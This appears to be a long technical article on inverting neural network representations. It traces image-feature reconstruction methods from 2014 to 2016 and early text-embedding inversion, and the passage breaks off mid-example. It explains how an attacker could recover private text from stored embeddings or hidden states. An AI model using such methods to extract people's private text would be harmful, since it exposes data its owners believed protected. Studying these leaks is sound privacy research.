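# What carried over from inverting image features to inverting language model representations

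## What it means to invert a representation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a series of lists of numbers. It computes each list from the one before, and the last list gives the network's answer. Each list, whether from a layer inside the network or from its output, is a *representation* of the input. *Inversion* means trying to recover the input, exactly or approximately, from a representation.

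Researchers began inverting the representations of image networks in 2014, and others began inverting the vectors that language models compute from text in 2020. The text work borrowed methods from the image work, along with the expectation that numbers which look meaningless still hold most of the information in the input. Whether these suited text depends a lot on how pictures differ from text and on what the two kinds of network do with them.

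### The networks

An image reaches a *convolutional network* as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes on computer vision, describes a small example. A convolutional layer slides filters over the grid. At each position, it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. A filter may come to respond to an edge at some angle or to a blotch of colour. The next step replaces every negative result with zero. A pooling layer then shrinks the grid, commonly by keeping only the largest number in each small block. Real networks repeat these steps several times. They end with "fully connected" layers, in which every output depends on every number in the previous layer. The last of these layers gives one score for each class, such as cat, dog or truck.

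The size of a layer's output relative to the input matters for inversion. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, takes in a 227 × 227 color image, or 154,587 numbers. Its first convolutional layer outputs 290,400 numbers, more than the image has. Its last layer outputs 1,000 class scores, less than a hundredth of the size of the input. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) dates the dominance of convolutional networks in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020. Since then, transformers, which came from language processing, have become dominant in computer vision too.

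A *transformer language model* reads text as *tokens*, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Typical tokens include "cious", "ing" and "pre" (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*), and a common word such as "is" often has its own token. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds a second vector that marks its position. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, mainly through attention, which adds information from other positions to each position's vector, weighted by how relevant the model computes those positions to be. A *hidden state* is the vector for one token position at one layer, so a text of ten tokens has ten hidden states at every layer.

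In the usual decoder-only language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at position *t* depends only on the first *t* tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) uses this fact to recover a text one token at a time. From the last hidden state, a language model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These next-token probabilities correspond to an image network's class scores.

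A *text embedding* is one fixed-length vector that represents a whole text. (The literature also uses "embedding" for the vector looked up for a single token.) Text embeddings are mainly used for search. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so a search system can embed a query and fetch the documents whose vectors lie nearest. Google's EmbeddingGemma is a typical model. A 24-layer transformer computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the model averages these vectors over all tokens, a step called *mean pooling*. Two linear maps then expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025, *EmbeddingGemma*). Some other models use the vector of the first or last token instead, but *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) lists Sentence-BERT, SimCSE, E5 and BGE, all widely used, among the models that average.

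So five tokens and five hundred tokens both end up as 768 numbers. Averaging need not erase word order, because each token's vector already carries traces of its position and its neighbours before the model takes the average. Phuong and Hutter point out that without the position vectors, a transformer would treat its input as a bag of words. Inversion is one way to find out how much of the order survives in a given model.

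### Given φ(x), find x

Inverting a representation means finding the input *x* given the representation *z* = φ(*x*), where φ is the model's computation from the input up to that representation. The computation φ can be the first few layers of an image network, a language model up to one of its hidden states, or a complete text embedding model. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) posed the problem in this form for convolutional networks. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) posed it for text embeddings, where *x* is a sequence of tokens instead of a grid of pixel values.

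Inverting a neural network by backpropagation dates from the 1980s. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, ran a toy text-to-speech network backwards, from sounds to spellings, by holding its trained weights fixed and adjusting its input. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, independently found the same method and observed that the input it recovers is not unique and depends on where the search starts.

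A *pre-image* of *z* is any input that the network maps to *z*, and there may be one, many or none. There are often many, which is why *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming* (Lu, Kita and Nishikawa, 1999) calls the inversion problem ill-posed. For example, if a pooling layer keeps only the largest of four numbers, (1, 5, 2, 0) and (5, 4, 4, 3) both become 5, and later layers cannot distinguish them. Adding random noise to a text embedding before storing it generally produces a vector with no pre-image, because texts form a discrete set while vectors fill a continuous space.

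A function is *injective* if it never maps two different inputs to the same output, so each of its outputs has exactly one pre-image. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that standard decoder-only language models are injective under certain conditions.

Exact equality is a strict standard, though, and in practice researchers often work with a looser one. A *near pre-image* of *z* is an input whose representation lies within a chosen distance of *z*. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, write the set of them as

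{ *x* : D(φ(*x*), *z*) ≤ ε }

where D is a measure of distance and ε a threshold. The researcher picks both. Huang and colleagues set ε to 0.1 in two of their case studies, but in one of them D was the straight-line distance relative to the length of *z*, and in the other it depended only on the angle between the vectors. An injective network can still have plenty of near pre-images, since two different sentences may get different vectors that lie very close together.

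When more than one input fits, something other than *z* has to decide between them. This is the job of the *prior*: what a method assumes or has learned about which inputs are likely before it sees the representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote theirs down by hand. They look for the image *x* that minimises

ℓ(φ(*x*), *z*) + λR(*x*)

where ℓ measures the mismatch between the representations, R is a penalty that grows when an image looks unlike a photograph (for instance, because neighbouring pixels jump about), and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, wrote down no such penalty. They trained a second network to output images, and it picked up a prior from its training pictures. For text, a language model can serve as the prior, because it assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens.

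A line of probability theory makes the division of labour exact. Let *p*(*x*) be the prior probability of a text *x*, and suppose φ always gives the same output for the same input. Then the probability of *x* given *z* is zero if *x* is not a pre-image of *z*, and otherwise

*p*(*x* | *z*) = *p*(*x*) / (the sum of *p* over all pre-images of *z*).

If a representation has only one pre-image, that pre-image has a posterior probability of 1, whatever the prior. A good prior may greatly shorten the search, but it cannot change the answer. If there are many pre-images, the prior alone ranks them. For example, if a vector determines every word of "the capital of France is Paris" except the last, a method with a decent prior would fill in "Paris" and reconstruct the sentence perfectly, even though the vector contains no information about that word.

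Methods also differ in the access they need. *White-box* access means having the network's weights and gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which to change the input so that its representation moves towards *z*. *Black-box* access means only being able to send inputs and read outputs, as when someone pays to use a company's embedding model over the internet. Someone with black-box access can still test a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with *z*. They can also collect as many pairs of text and vector as they are willing to pay for. In 2023, Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each at $35.

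### Two reasons for inverting

People invert representations for two different reasons, and a reconstruction that is good evidence for one may be poor evidence for the other.

One reason to invert a representation is to learn what information the network keeps. An image classifier can discard whatever doesn't help it name the object, and it is hard to tell from its weights what it has discarded. Mahendran and Vedaldi asked how well an image can be rebuilt from its encoding, and they deliberately produced several reconstructions of the same image because the differences between them show what the network ignores. Huang and colleagues define the information in a vector as whatever its near pre-images (the inputs encoded close to it) have in common. If every sentence about John, such as "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", is encoded close to a vector, and no sentence about anybody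 else is, then the vector encodes only that the subject is John.

The other reason to invert a representation is to test whether a stored vector exposes private input. Many organisations keep text embeddings in vector databases run by outside firms. Morris and colleagues consider a case in which the data owner sends the outside firm only embeddings, never the text. Słowikowski and Majewski point to a similar arrangement with hidden states, in which a user's device runs the first layers of a model and sends the output to a server that runs the rest. These arrangements protect privacy only if the text is hard to recover from the vectors.

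The two purposes call for different priors. A researcher who wants to know what the network keeps wants a weak prior, or at least a well-understood one, because whatever the prior supplies did not come from the representation. An attacker wants the strongest prior available, because a reconstruction that contains the right patient's name does the same harm wherever the name came from. A fair test of the vector, though, would also check how often one could guess the name without it. In both cases, when a method cannot recover the input, it is hard to tell whether the information is gone or the method is not good enough.

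### Measuring a reconstruction

Call the reconstruction *x̂*. One can compare it with the original in two places.

*Error in feature space* is the distance between φ(*x̂*), the reconstruction's representation, and the target *z*. The raw distance means little by itself because representations are more spread out in some networks than in others. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore divide it by the average distance between the representations of different test images. An error of 100% then means that the reconstruction's representation is as far from the target as an unrelated image's would typically be.

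*Error in input space* compares the inputs themselves. For images, Dosovitskiy and Brox divide the distance between the pixel values of *x* and *x̂* by the average distance between two test images. This error can disagree badly with the feature error, because when *z* has many pre-images, a search can find a picture that looks nothing like the original but has a feature error close to zero. Pixel error can also be worse for a sharp reconstruction with every object a little out of place than for a blurry one, though most people would call the sharp one the better likeness.

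Subtracting one sentence from another makes no sense, so for text the comparison in input space counts tokens. Suppose the original is

"the nurse called the doctor before the operation began"

and the reconstruction is

"the doctor called the nurse before the operation began",

and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token.

*Exact match* is the share of texts recovered with every token right. This text is not one of them, so it contributes zero.

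*Token F1* ignores token order. It combines precision (the share of guessed tokens that occur in the original) with recall (the share of the original's tokens that occur in the guess) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Both sentences consist of the same words, so precision, recall and token F1 are all 1, even though the guess has the wrong person making the call.

*BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, falls in between because it also checks short runs of words. The standard version calculates the shares of the guess's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the original. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, reduced if the guess is shorter than the original. Here the shares are 9 of 9, 6 of 8, 2 of 7 and 1 of 6, so the BLEU score is about 43 out of 100.

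Exact match is a strict measure, especially for long texts. A method that got each token right 99% of the time, independently, would recover about 72% of 32-token texts exactly but only 28% of 128-token texts. An exact-match figure is therefore hard to interpret without the text length.

*Cosine similarity*, finally, is the usual feature-space measure for text embeddings. For two vectors *a* and *b* it is *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. An attacker can compute it without knowing the original text, by embedding the guess and comparing it with the stored vector, a step known as *re-embedding*. But when the similarity is close to 1, it may barely distinguish a guess with factual errors from one that is almost exact. Morris and colleagues print successive guesses at a sentence about a German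 glass artist. One guess has the wrong birthday and birthplace, and the next differs from the original by only a comma, yet both have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original, to two decimals.

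## Two ways of reconstructing images from network features, 2014 to 2016

Before convolutional networks became dominant, computer vision relied on hand-designed features. The *histogram of oriented gradients* (HOG), for example, divides a picture into small cells and records how much the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. By 2014 several groups had reconstructed recognisable pictures from such features. That year, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted the features of a deep network, a close copy of AlexNet, and in 2015 Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted almost the same network by a different method. Their reconstructions from the deepest layers preserved the colours and positions of objects, which the 2014 reconstructions had lost.

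### Searching for a matching image

Written out in full, the objective that Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised is

‖φ(σ*x*) − *z*‖² / ‖*z*‖² + λ₁R₁(*x*) + λ₂R₂(*x*)

Dividing the mismatch by ‖*z*‖² puts it on a similar scale in every layer. The constant σ is the typical length of a natural image, treated as a single vector, so the search can use an *x* of length about 1. The penalty has two parts, R₁ and R₂.

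R₁ is the *alpha-norm*, the sum of |*xᵢ*|^α over all pixels, where *xᵢ* is a pixel's value minus the mean pixel value. Mahendran and Vedaldi set α to 6. Doubling *xᵢ* then multiplies its contribution to the sum by 64, so the penalty has little effect on ordinary pixels but stops the search from producing extremely bright or dark ones.

R₂ is a version of *total variation*, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. It is the sum over all pixels of

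(*h*² + *v*²)^(β/2)

where *h* is the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, and *v* the difference between the pixel and the one below. Total variation proper has β = 1, but with that setting the reconstructions came out covered in small spikes. The trouble is that a single jump of 100 between neighbours then costs exactly as much as ten steps of 10, so the search gains nothing by spreading a change over several pixels. With β = 2 the jump costs 10,000 and the ten steps together cost 1,000. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose 2, which removed the spikes and also washed out the edges. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, a much longer version of the same work, concede in a footnote that with β = 2 this is no longer total variation but a plain quadratic penalty.

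The hand-made prior encodes only two assumptions about photographs, that pixel values stay within bounds and that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. It contains no information about specific things in them, such as the colour of the sky or the number of necks a flamingo has.

The search starts from random noise, so that everything specific to the original image has to come from *z*. At each step, the program runs the current image through the network and computes the objective. Backpropagation then gives the gradient with respect to the pixels, while the network's weights stay fixed. The program changes the pixels by

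0.9 × (the previous change) − η × (the gradient)

where η is the step size. Carrying over nine-tenths of the previous change, a trick known as *momentum*, smooths the path. After a few hundred steps the program cuts η to a tenth and carries on until the image settles.

The method requires a derivative for every operation in φ, so Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote HOG as a small convolutional network to run the method on it as well. This let them compare their method with HOGgle, an earlier program trained on examples to invert HOG. Their method reached an average feature error of 28%, against 66% for HOGgle, but took 60 seconds per image, while HOGgle took two or three on the same processor.

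"Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them" inverted the output of each of AlexNet's 20 processing steps for 100 images from the ImageNet validation set, which the network had not seen in training. It did this with three strengths of the smoothness penalty, each ten times the one before. The table gives the average feature error for four of the layers. As before, 100% is the typical distance between the features of two different test images.

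| Layer | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV1 (first convolutional layer) | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| CONV5 (last convolutional layer) | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| FC6 (fully connected, 4,096 numbers) | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% |
| FC8 (class scores, 1,000 numbers) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The last layer has the lowest errors, which is less surprising than it sounds because the search can adjust 154,587 pixel values to match only 1,000 numbers. Of the three errors for this layer, Mahendran and Vedaldi reported the worst, 8.5%, because they chose the strength of the penalty largely by looking at the images. When they lowered the penalty considerably, the features still matched very accurately, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image".

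The network gives nearly the same class scores to a photograph and to a great many patterns that nobody would take for one. Feature error cannot rule out these patterns, so the penalty has to do it. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their own visual judgments with those of 13 people unfamiliar with this kind of research, who saw pairs of reconstructions and chose the one whose content was easier to understand. At every layer tested, reconstructions made with some penalty did better than those made with none, and for very deep layers a strong penalty did best.

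With the penalties tuned in this way, the reconstructions got worse with depth. Those from the convolutional layers looked like photographs but became fuzzier with each layer. Those from the fully connected layers were jumbles of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo showed several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes. AlexNet still assigned most of these pictures to the same class as the original. In the 2016 version, with a suitable penalty, it did so more than 80% of the time for most layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the deepest layers hold just a sketch of the objects, and that this is enough for classification.

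Researchers still use this method largely as it was in 2014. *Hypersolid* (2026), which presents a new way of training vision models, inspects the resulting features by optimising pixels to match a target embedding, with a total-variation penalty. The main refinement is to start with a 28 × 28 pixel image and enlarge it in stages to 224 × 224.

### Training a network to output the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a second network, a *decoder*, that takes in the features and outputs an image, so inversion requires no search. Their decoder for FC8 passes the 1,000 class scores through three fully connected layers and arranges the result as a 4 × 4 grid with 256 values in each cell. Five "up-convolutional" layers follow. Each doubles the grid's height and width, filling the new cells with zeros, and then slides filters over it. The output is a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels. They trained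 a separate decoder for each layer on the ImageNet training set, going through the images between 15 and 60 times, and left AlexNet's weights unchanged.

The training objective was the squared error between the original pixels and the decoder's output, averaged over the training images:

E‖*x* − *f*(φ(*x*))‖²

To see what such a decoder learns, fix one feature vector *z* and let *m* be the average of all its pre-images, each weighted by its probability given *z*. If the decoder outputs the image *g* for this *z*, its expected squared error is

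E‖*x* − *g*‖² = E‖*x* − *m*‖² + ‖*m* − *g*‖²

The first term on the right measures how much the pre-images differ, and the decoder can't change it. The second term is zero only when *g* = *m*, so the best possible output is the average, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the *expected pre-image*.

Take the simplest case. Two equally likely images have the same features and are the same in every pixel but one, which is black (0) in one image and white (255) in the other. The decoder can get all the other pixels exactly right. For the odd one, an output of *g* has an expected squared error of

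½*g*² + ½(255 − *g*)²

Answering either "black" or "white" gives an expected squared error of 32,512.5. The minimum is at *g* = 127.5, where the error is half that, so a perfectly trained decoder outputs a mid-grey pixel even though the original pixel was certainly not grey. The same averaging happens at every edge and blade of grass whose position the features do not determine, which blurs the picture.

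In the same example, if the image with the white pixel were three times as common in the training set, the best output would be 191.25. The decoder learns this prior from the frequencies in its training data, without a hand-written rule about white pixels. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's search, by contrast, if the features do not depend on the pixel at all, the mismatch term gives it no gradient, and the smoothness penalty moves it towards the values of its neighbours, however common or rare the result is in real photographs.

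Dosovitskiy and Brox treated the blur in their reconstructions as useful information. The average of the pre-images is sharp where they all agree and blurred where they differ, so the amount of blur shows how much the features leave undetermined. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi objected that an average may be less useful than a set of separate pre-images for someone who wants to know how the images can vary. The objection is reasonable, because a grey smear over a flamingo's legs does not show whether the legs could have been elsewhere or a different colour.

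A decoder needs only a single forward pass, which takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. Dosovitskiy and Brox give 6 seconds for the search, 1,200 times as long. Their figure seems to come from the 60 seconds for HOG and the tenfold speed-up on graphics processors that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported, and it is probably too low for deep layers, where the search takes longer. But the decoder must be trained first, so it saves time only for someone with many images to invert from the same layer.

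The decoder also needs only pairs of images and features, not gradients of φ. Dosovitskiy and Brox demonstrated this on *local binary patterns*, hand-designed features that record which of the eight pixels around each pixel are brighter than it. Gradient descent cannot invert these features because they have no useful derivative, but the decoder inverted them with an average pixel error of 38% (again relative to the distance between two unrelated images).

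### Why they disagreed about colour and position

The decoder produced blurry pictures from FC7 and FC8, but the colours were right and large objects were roughly where they belonged. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that these layers are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect. The search produced sharper pictures from the same layers but lost the colours and positions.

Much of the conflict disappears once one asks what each method was trying to get right. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, describe the two methods as approximating two different inverses. A search looks for an image whose features match the target, so it aims at

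φ(inverse(*z*)) ≈ *z*

while a decoder trained on pixels aims at

inverse(φ(*x*)) ≈ *x*

If each feature vector came from exactly one image, a search and a decoder would produce the same reconstruction. When several images share a feature vector, a search may stop at any image whose features nearly match. A decoder outputs the average of the possible images, because the features don't identify the original.

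The errors follow the same pattern. For FC8, the search had a feature error of 9% and a pixel error of 84%, so its pictures were nearly as far from the originals, pixel by pixel, as unrelated photographs. The 2015 decoder's pixel error was 58%. Dosovitskiy and Brox did not report its feature error, but in 2016 they trained a larger decoder for FC6 in the same way, on pixels alone, and got a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. A person would recognise the scene in the blurry average, but its AlexNet features were not much closer to the original's than an unrelated picture's would be, because an average of pre-images is usually not a pre-image.

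HOG shows even more clearly that the ranking of methods depends on which error is measured. The search had a feature error of 28%, compared with 66% for HOGgle. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured the pixel error of the same two methods and found 63% for the search and 61% for HOGgle. Their own decoder scored 24%, which they admit is to be expected because it explicitly minimises pixel error. Mahendran and Vedaldi defended feature error because they wanted to learn what the network discards, not to produce a likeness.

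The deep layers most likely do contain colour and position, but only faintly. Suppose that moving a flamingo from left to right changes the FC8 scores only a little. A search that starts from noise may form a wing in one place and a neck in another, since each piece brings the scores closer to the target. By the time the error is down to 9%, the picture may have three flamingos in the wrong places, and neither penalty discourages this. The smoothness penalty also treats all the colour channels alike, so it does not favour pink over green. The decoder, by contrast, is trained to reduce pixel error, and getting colour and position right reduces it greatly because much of it comes from the colours of large areas. Over a million training photographs, the decoder can learn to use even small regularities in the scores. If this interpretation is right, a search's failure to restore a property is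 only weak evidence that the features lack it.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, still divides the field into searches and learned decoders. Many images can match the same features, and the starting point, penalty and path of the optimisation determine which one a search finds. A learned decoder's output depends on both the representation and what the decoder learned from its training data.

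### Colours from greyscale features

A drawback of a learned prior is that it can fill in details the features don't contain, and get them wrong. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this with hand-designed features. They converted the images to greyscale before computing HOG, local binary patterns and SIFT (a description of the image around a few thousand distinctive points), so none of these features contained any information about colour. The decoders still produced colour images. Sky, sea, grass and trees often came out in the right colours. In other cases, such as pictures of people, the decoder left areas grey, and occasionally it produced the wrong colour.

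We would expect grey areas in the expected pre-image because clothes come in all colours, which average to a dull grey. Grass is nearly always green, so the average over grassy pre-images is green too. The decoder evidently detected the texture of grass in the features and added the usual green.

The decoder also restored dark regions as dark, even though HOG normalises its measurements and so should not record how bright a region is. Dosovitskiy and Brox suspected that the normalisation might have left some trace of the brightness, but multiplying the input image by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the reconstruction. The decoder must therefore have inferred the brightness from other things, for example by adding up the gradients across the picture.

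This makes it hard to tell from a good reconstruction what the features contain. Comparing several decoders doesn't help much. The decoders for the three kinds of greyscale feature typically agreed on the colours, including colours that none of them could have read from its input, presumably because all three had learned from the same photographs. A more direct sign of how much a decoder contributes is that when Dosovitskiy and Brox fed their AlexNet decoders random numbers with roughly the right statistics, those for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic pictures.

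One way to tell whether a reconstruction's colour comes from the features or from what the reconstruction network learned in training is to recolour the image and see whether the reconstruction changes to match. Dosovitskiy and Brox made a photograph of a red apple green and then blue, and recovered each hue from AlexNet's class scores. Blue apples are rare in training sets, so the blue had to come from the features.

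Another way is to compare two networks using the same kind of decoder and the same training images, so that the decoder's prior helps both about equally. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, did this for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two closely related transformers that turn images into features. They trained squared-error decoders on 115,000 photographs, and the reconstructions from SigLIP2 were clearly better at all four image sizes. SigLIP was trained only to match images with captions. SigLIP2 was also trained on other tasks, such as predicting masked parts of the image, and Allakhverdov and colleagues attribute the difference to these tasks. The two models' training data also differed somewhat, which may explain part of the difference. The results are decent evidence that SigLIP2's features retain more of the image than SigLIP's,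 but weaker evidence of how much either retains in absolute terms.

### How much was lost, and how much the decoder missed

To separate the information AlexNet had lost from the information their decoder had failed to use, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress an image and restore it. They used AlexNet up to a given layer and the decoder for that layer, as before, but now trained AlexNet's weights too. The layer sizes stayed the same, and the only difference was that the features were now trained for reconstruction instead of classification.

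The autoencoders did much better from the higher layers. From CONV5, they restored the input almost perfectly. From the fully connected layers, their images were also blurry, but far less so than those from the original AlexNet. So 4,096 numbers can hold much more of an image than was recovered from AlexNet's FC6, and a decoder of this design can turn them back into pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox take the gap as an estimate of the information that AlexNet loses because its training rewards only classification. This estimate is probably too high, since training the encoder and decoder together also lets the encoder store information in a form that suits the decoder. AlexNet may keep some details in a form that this decoder could not decode.

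Dosovitskiy and Brox also studied how the features encode an image. In FC6, where every feature is zero or positive, they replaced all the positive values with a single fixed value, chosen to keep the vector's length the same. Each of the 4,096 features was then either on or off, but the reconstructed image hardly changed. The same was nearly true of FC7. Setting a random half of the features to zero did more damage, even though AlexNet was trained with *dropout*, which also zeroes a random half of them.

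Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded from this that virtually all the information about the image in FC6 lies in the pattern of which features are on. That pattern takes up 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, about a three-hundredth of the input at one byte per colour value. But the reconstructions from FC6 were rough even with the exact values, with a pixel error of around 50%, so the experiment shows only that those values add little to what this decoder could recover. A better decoder might be able to use them. The exact values do seem to help identify which features matter. Removing the weakest half of the active features and reducing the rest to on or off made the reconstructions only slightly worse, while removing a random half made them substantially worse.

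The autoencoders lacked this robustness, and small disturbances of their features spoiled the pictures. The on-off code appeared only in the network trained to classify with dropout, so this architecture alone does not produce it.

Later work found a similar tolerance in other networks, without a learned decoder. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet images, then used a 2014-style search to find images that matched the noisy features. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, a deeper convolutional network, the recovered images still had a correlation above 0.9 with the originals when the correlation between the noisy and original features had fallen to 0.3. They found a similar pattern in the lower layers of two vision transformers. Some runs used a prior based on the structure of an untrained network to suppress fine-grained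 artefacts, but the results held without it. A prior learned from photographs cannot explain this tolerance, because the method did not use one.

### Sharper pictures in 2016

By early 2016, some reconstructions were sharp but had the wrong layout, while others had the right layout but were blurred. Dosovitskiy and Brox traced the blur to the loss. They gave the example of a pattern of black and white stripes shifted sideways by one stripe, which makes every pixel wrong and the pixel error as large as it can be. A uniformly grey image has half that error, so a decoder trained on pixel error learns to output grey, even though people would judge the shifted stripes to be the better reconstruction.

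Their new decoder had a loss with three parts, each with its own weight:

- a *perceptual* loss, the squared distance between the features of the output and those of the original image in some trained network (usually CONV5 of AlexNet);
- an *adversarial* loss, −log *D*(*g*), where *D*(*g*) is the probability that a further network, the *discriminator*, assigns to the output *g* being a real photograph;
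- the old squared pixel error.

The perceptual loss hardly changes when a detail moves by a few pixels, but it rises when an edge or a texture disappears, so the grey image no longer gives the lowest loss. The discriminator trains alongside the decoder and learns to tell real photographs from the decoder's outputs, while the decoder learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. This replaces the hand-written penalty of 2014 with a learned measure of how much an image looks like a photograph.

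To see whether all three parts were needed, Dosovitskiy and Brox removed them in turn and inverted FC6. With the pixel error alone, the images were again blurry. Without the adversarial loss, they were very noisy because many unnatural images share the features of a natural one, a problem Mahendran and Vedaldi had met two years earlier. Without the pixel error, the method still worked, but training was less stable and the images had artefacts at their borders.

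The decoder without the perceptual loss produced sharp pictures, but they did not show the objects in the original. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry average passes the discriminator and keeps the pixel error low, so a sharp picture is not evidence that the features contain the details it shows.

With all three parts, reconstructions from CONV5 were nearly perfect, and those from the fully connected layers kept the colours and the positions of large objects. The table shows the average errors that Dosovitskiy and Brox measured for the three methods in 2016. Each cell lists the pixel error first and the feature error second.

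| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2014 (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 71% / 19% | 80% / 19% | 82% / 16% | 84% / 9% |
| Squared-error decoder, 2015 (Dosovitskiy and Brox) | 35% / not given | 51% / not given | 56% / not given | 58% / not given |
| Three-part loss, 2016 (Dosovitskiy and Brox) | 43% / 37% | 55% / 48% | 61% / 45% | 63% / 29% |

The new decoder does not have the lowest error in any column. Its pixel errors are a little higher than those of the 2015 decoder, and its feature errors are well above those of the search. But it does fairly well on both measures, and its pictures look far better than either method's, a difference that neither kind of error reflects.

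Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested an image counterpart of re-embedding. They put a reconstruction back through AlexNet, decoded the new features, and repeated the cycle up to 20 times. Several rounds hardly changed the picture with the new decoder, but with a decoder trained on squared pixel error alone, the pictures quickly drifted away from the original, as one would expect if the blurry average has the wrong features. They used this only as a test and did not try to correct the picture using the difference between the two sets of features. The decoder gave a single image for each feature vector, and they left sampling several as an open problem.

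This combination of losses is still in use. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) used pixel, perceptual and adversarial losses to train decoders on the features of frozen vision transformers, with the aim of building image generators on top of those features. The decoders had lower (better) FID scores than SD-VAE, an autoencoder built for reconstruction, although many researchers had assumed that encoders trained to capture what an image means could not support faithful reconstruction. SD-VAE scored 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the SigLIP2 decoder, 0.49 for the decoder for DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and 0.16 for the decoder for MAE, which learns by filling in masked patches.

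But FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images without comparing each reconstruction with its original, so a decoder that invents plausible detail can score well. These encoders also compress much less than AlexNet's deep layers. The DINOv2 features are 256 vectors of 768 numbers, or 196,608 numbers in total, the same as the number of colour values in a 256 × 256 image. Even so, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* that summing the features of the last several layers, instead of using only the final one, greatly improves the reconstructions. The earlier layers keep more of the fine spatial detail, much as they did in AlexNet.

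## The first reconstructions from text embeddings, 2020

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried both image methods on text. They searched for words whose embedding matches a given vector and trained decoders to predict the words from the vector. They cited the AlexNet inversions of Mahendran and Vedaldi and of Dosovitskiy and Brox, but they were studying privacy and wanted to know whether someone who receives only the vectors can read the text.

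*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) had already taken inspiration from image inversion and noted that the basic units of language are words, not pixels. Song and Raghunathan described text as "discrete and sparse", while people often treat images as continuous and dense. Text is discrete because each position holds one word or another, with nothing in between, and sparse because a sentence contains only a handful of the tens of thousands of words in the vocabulary. Discreteness makes the search much harder, but sparsity turned out to help because it narrows down which words could have produced a given vector.

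### Gradient steps between words

Inverting a text embedding by trying every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 words gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ texts of ten words. There are even more possible images, but a search over images can follow the gradient instead of trying every one.

A pixel can change from green to red in small steps, and every value in between is a colour. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that the word "green" can't be changed gradually into the word "red" in this way. A language model turns words into vectors, which a program can change by small amounts, but the model's lookup table has only one vector per word. After a single gradient step, the vector for "green" is no longer in the table, and no text produces it.

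Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, measured how far such a search strays from real words. They were looking for five-word phrases that strongly activate a chosen neuron, a different goal from inversion but one that runs into the same obstacle. When they let gradient steps change the word vectors freely, the resulting vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word. Replacing each vector with its nearest word produced phrases that activated the neurons less than phrases they found by searching a collection of captions.

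Song and Raghunathan kept their search closer to real words by letting it change only the proportions in which it mixes them. For each position in the text, their program keeps a score *s_w* for every word *w* in the vocabulary. If *v_w* is the vector for *w*, the model receives at that position the mixture

Σ *p_w* *v_w*, with *p_w* = exp(*s_w*/T) / Σ exp(*s_u*/T)

where both sums run over the whole vocabulary. This formula for the weights *p_w* is the *softmax*. It makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1. The scores can change smoothly, so backpropagation can supply a gradient, and the search adjusts them to reduce the squared distance between the mixture's embedding and the target. At the end, the program picks the word with the highest score at each position.

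This last step, the rounding, can ruin a perfect fit. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, with vectors

A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.5, 0.5)

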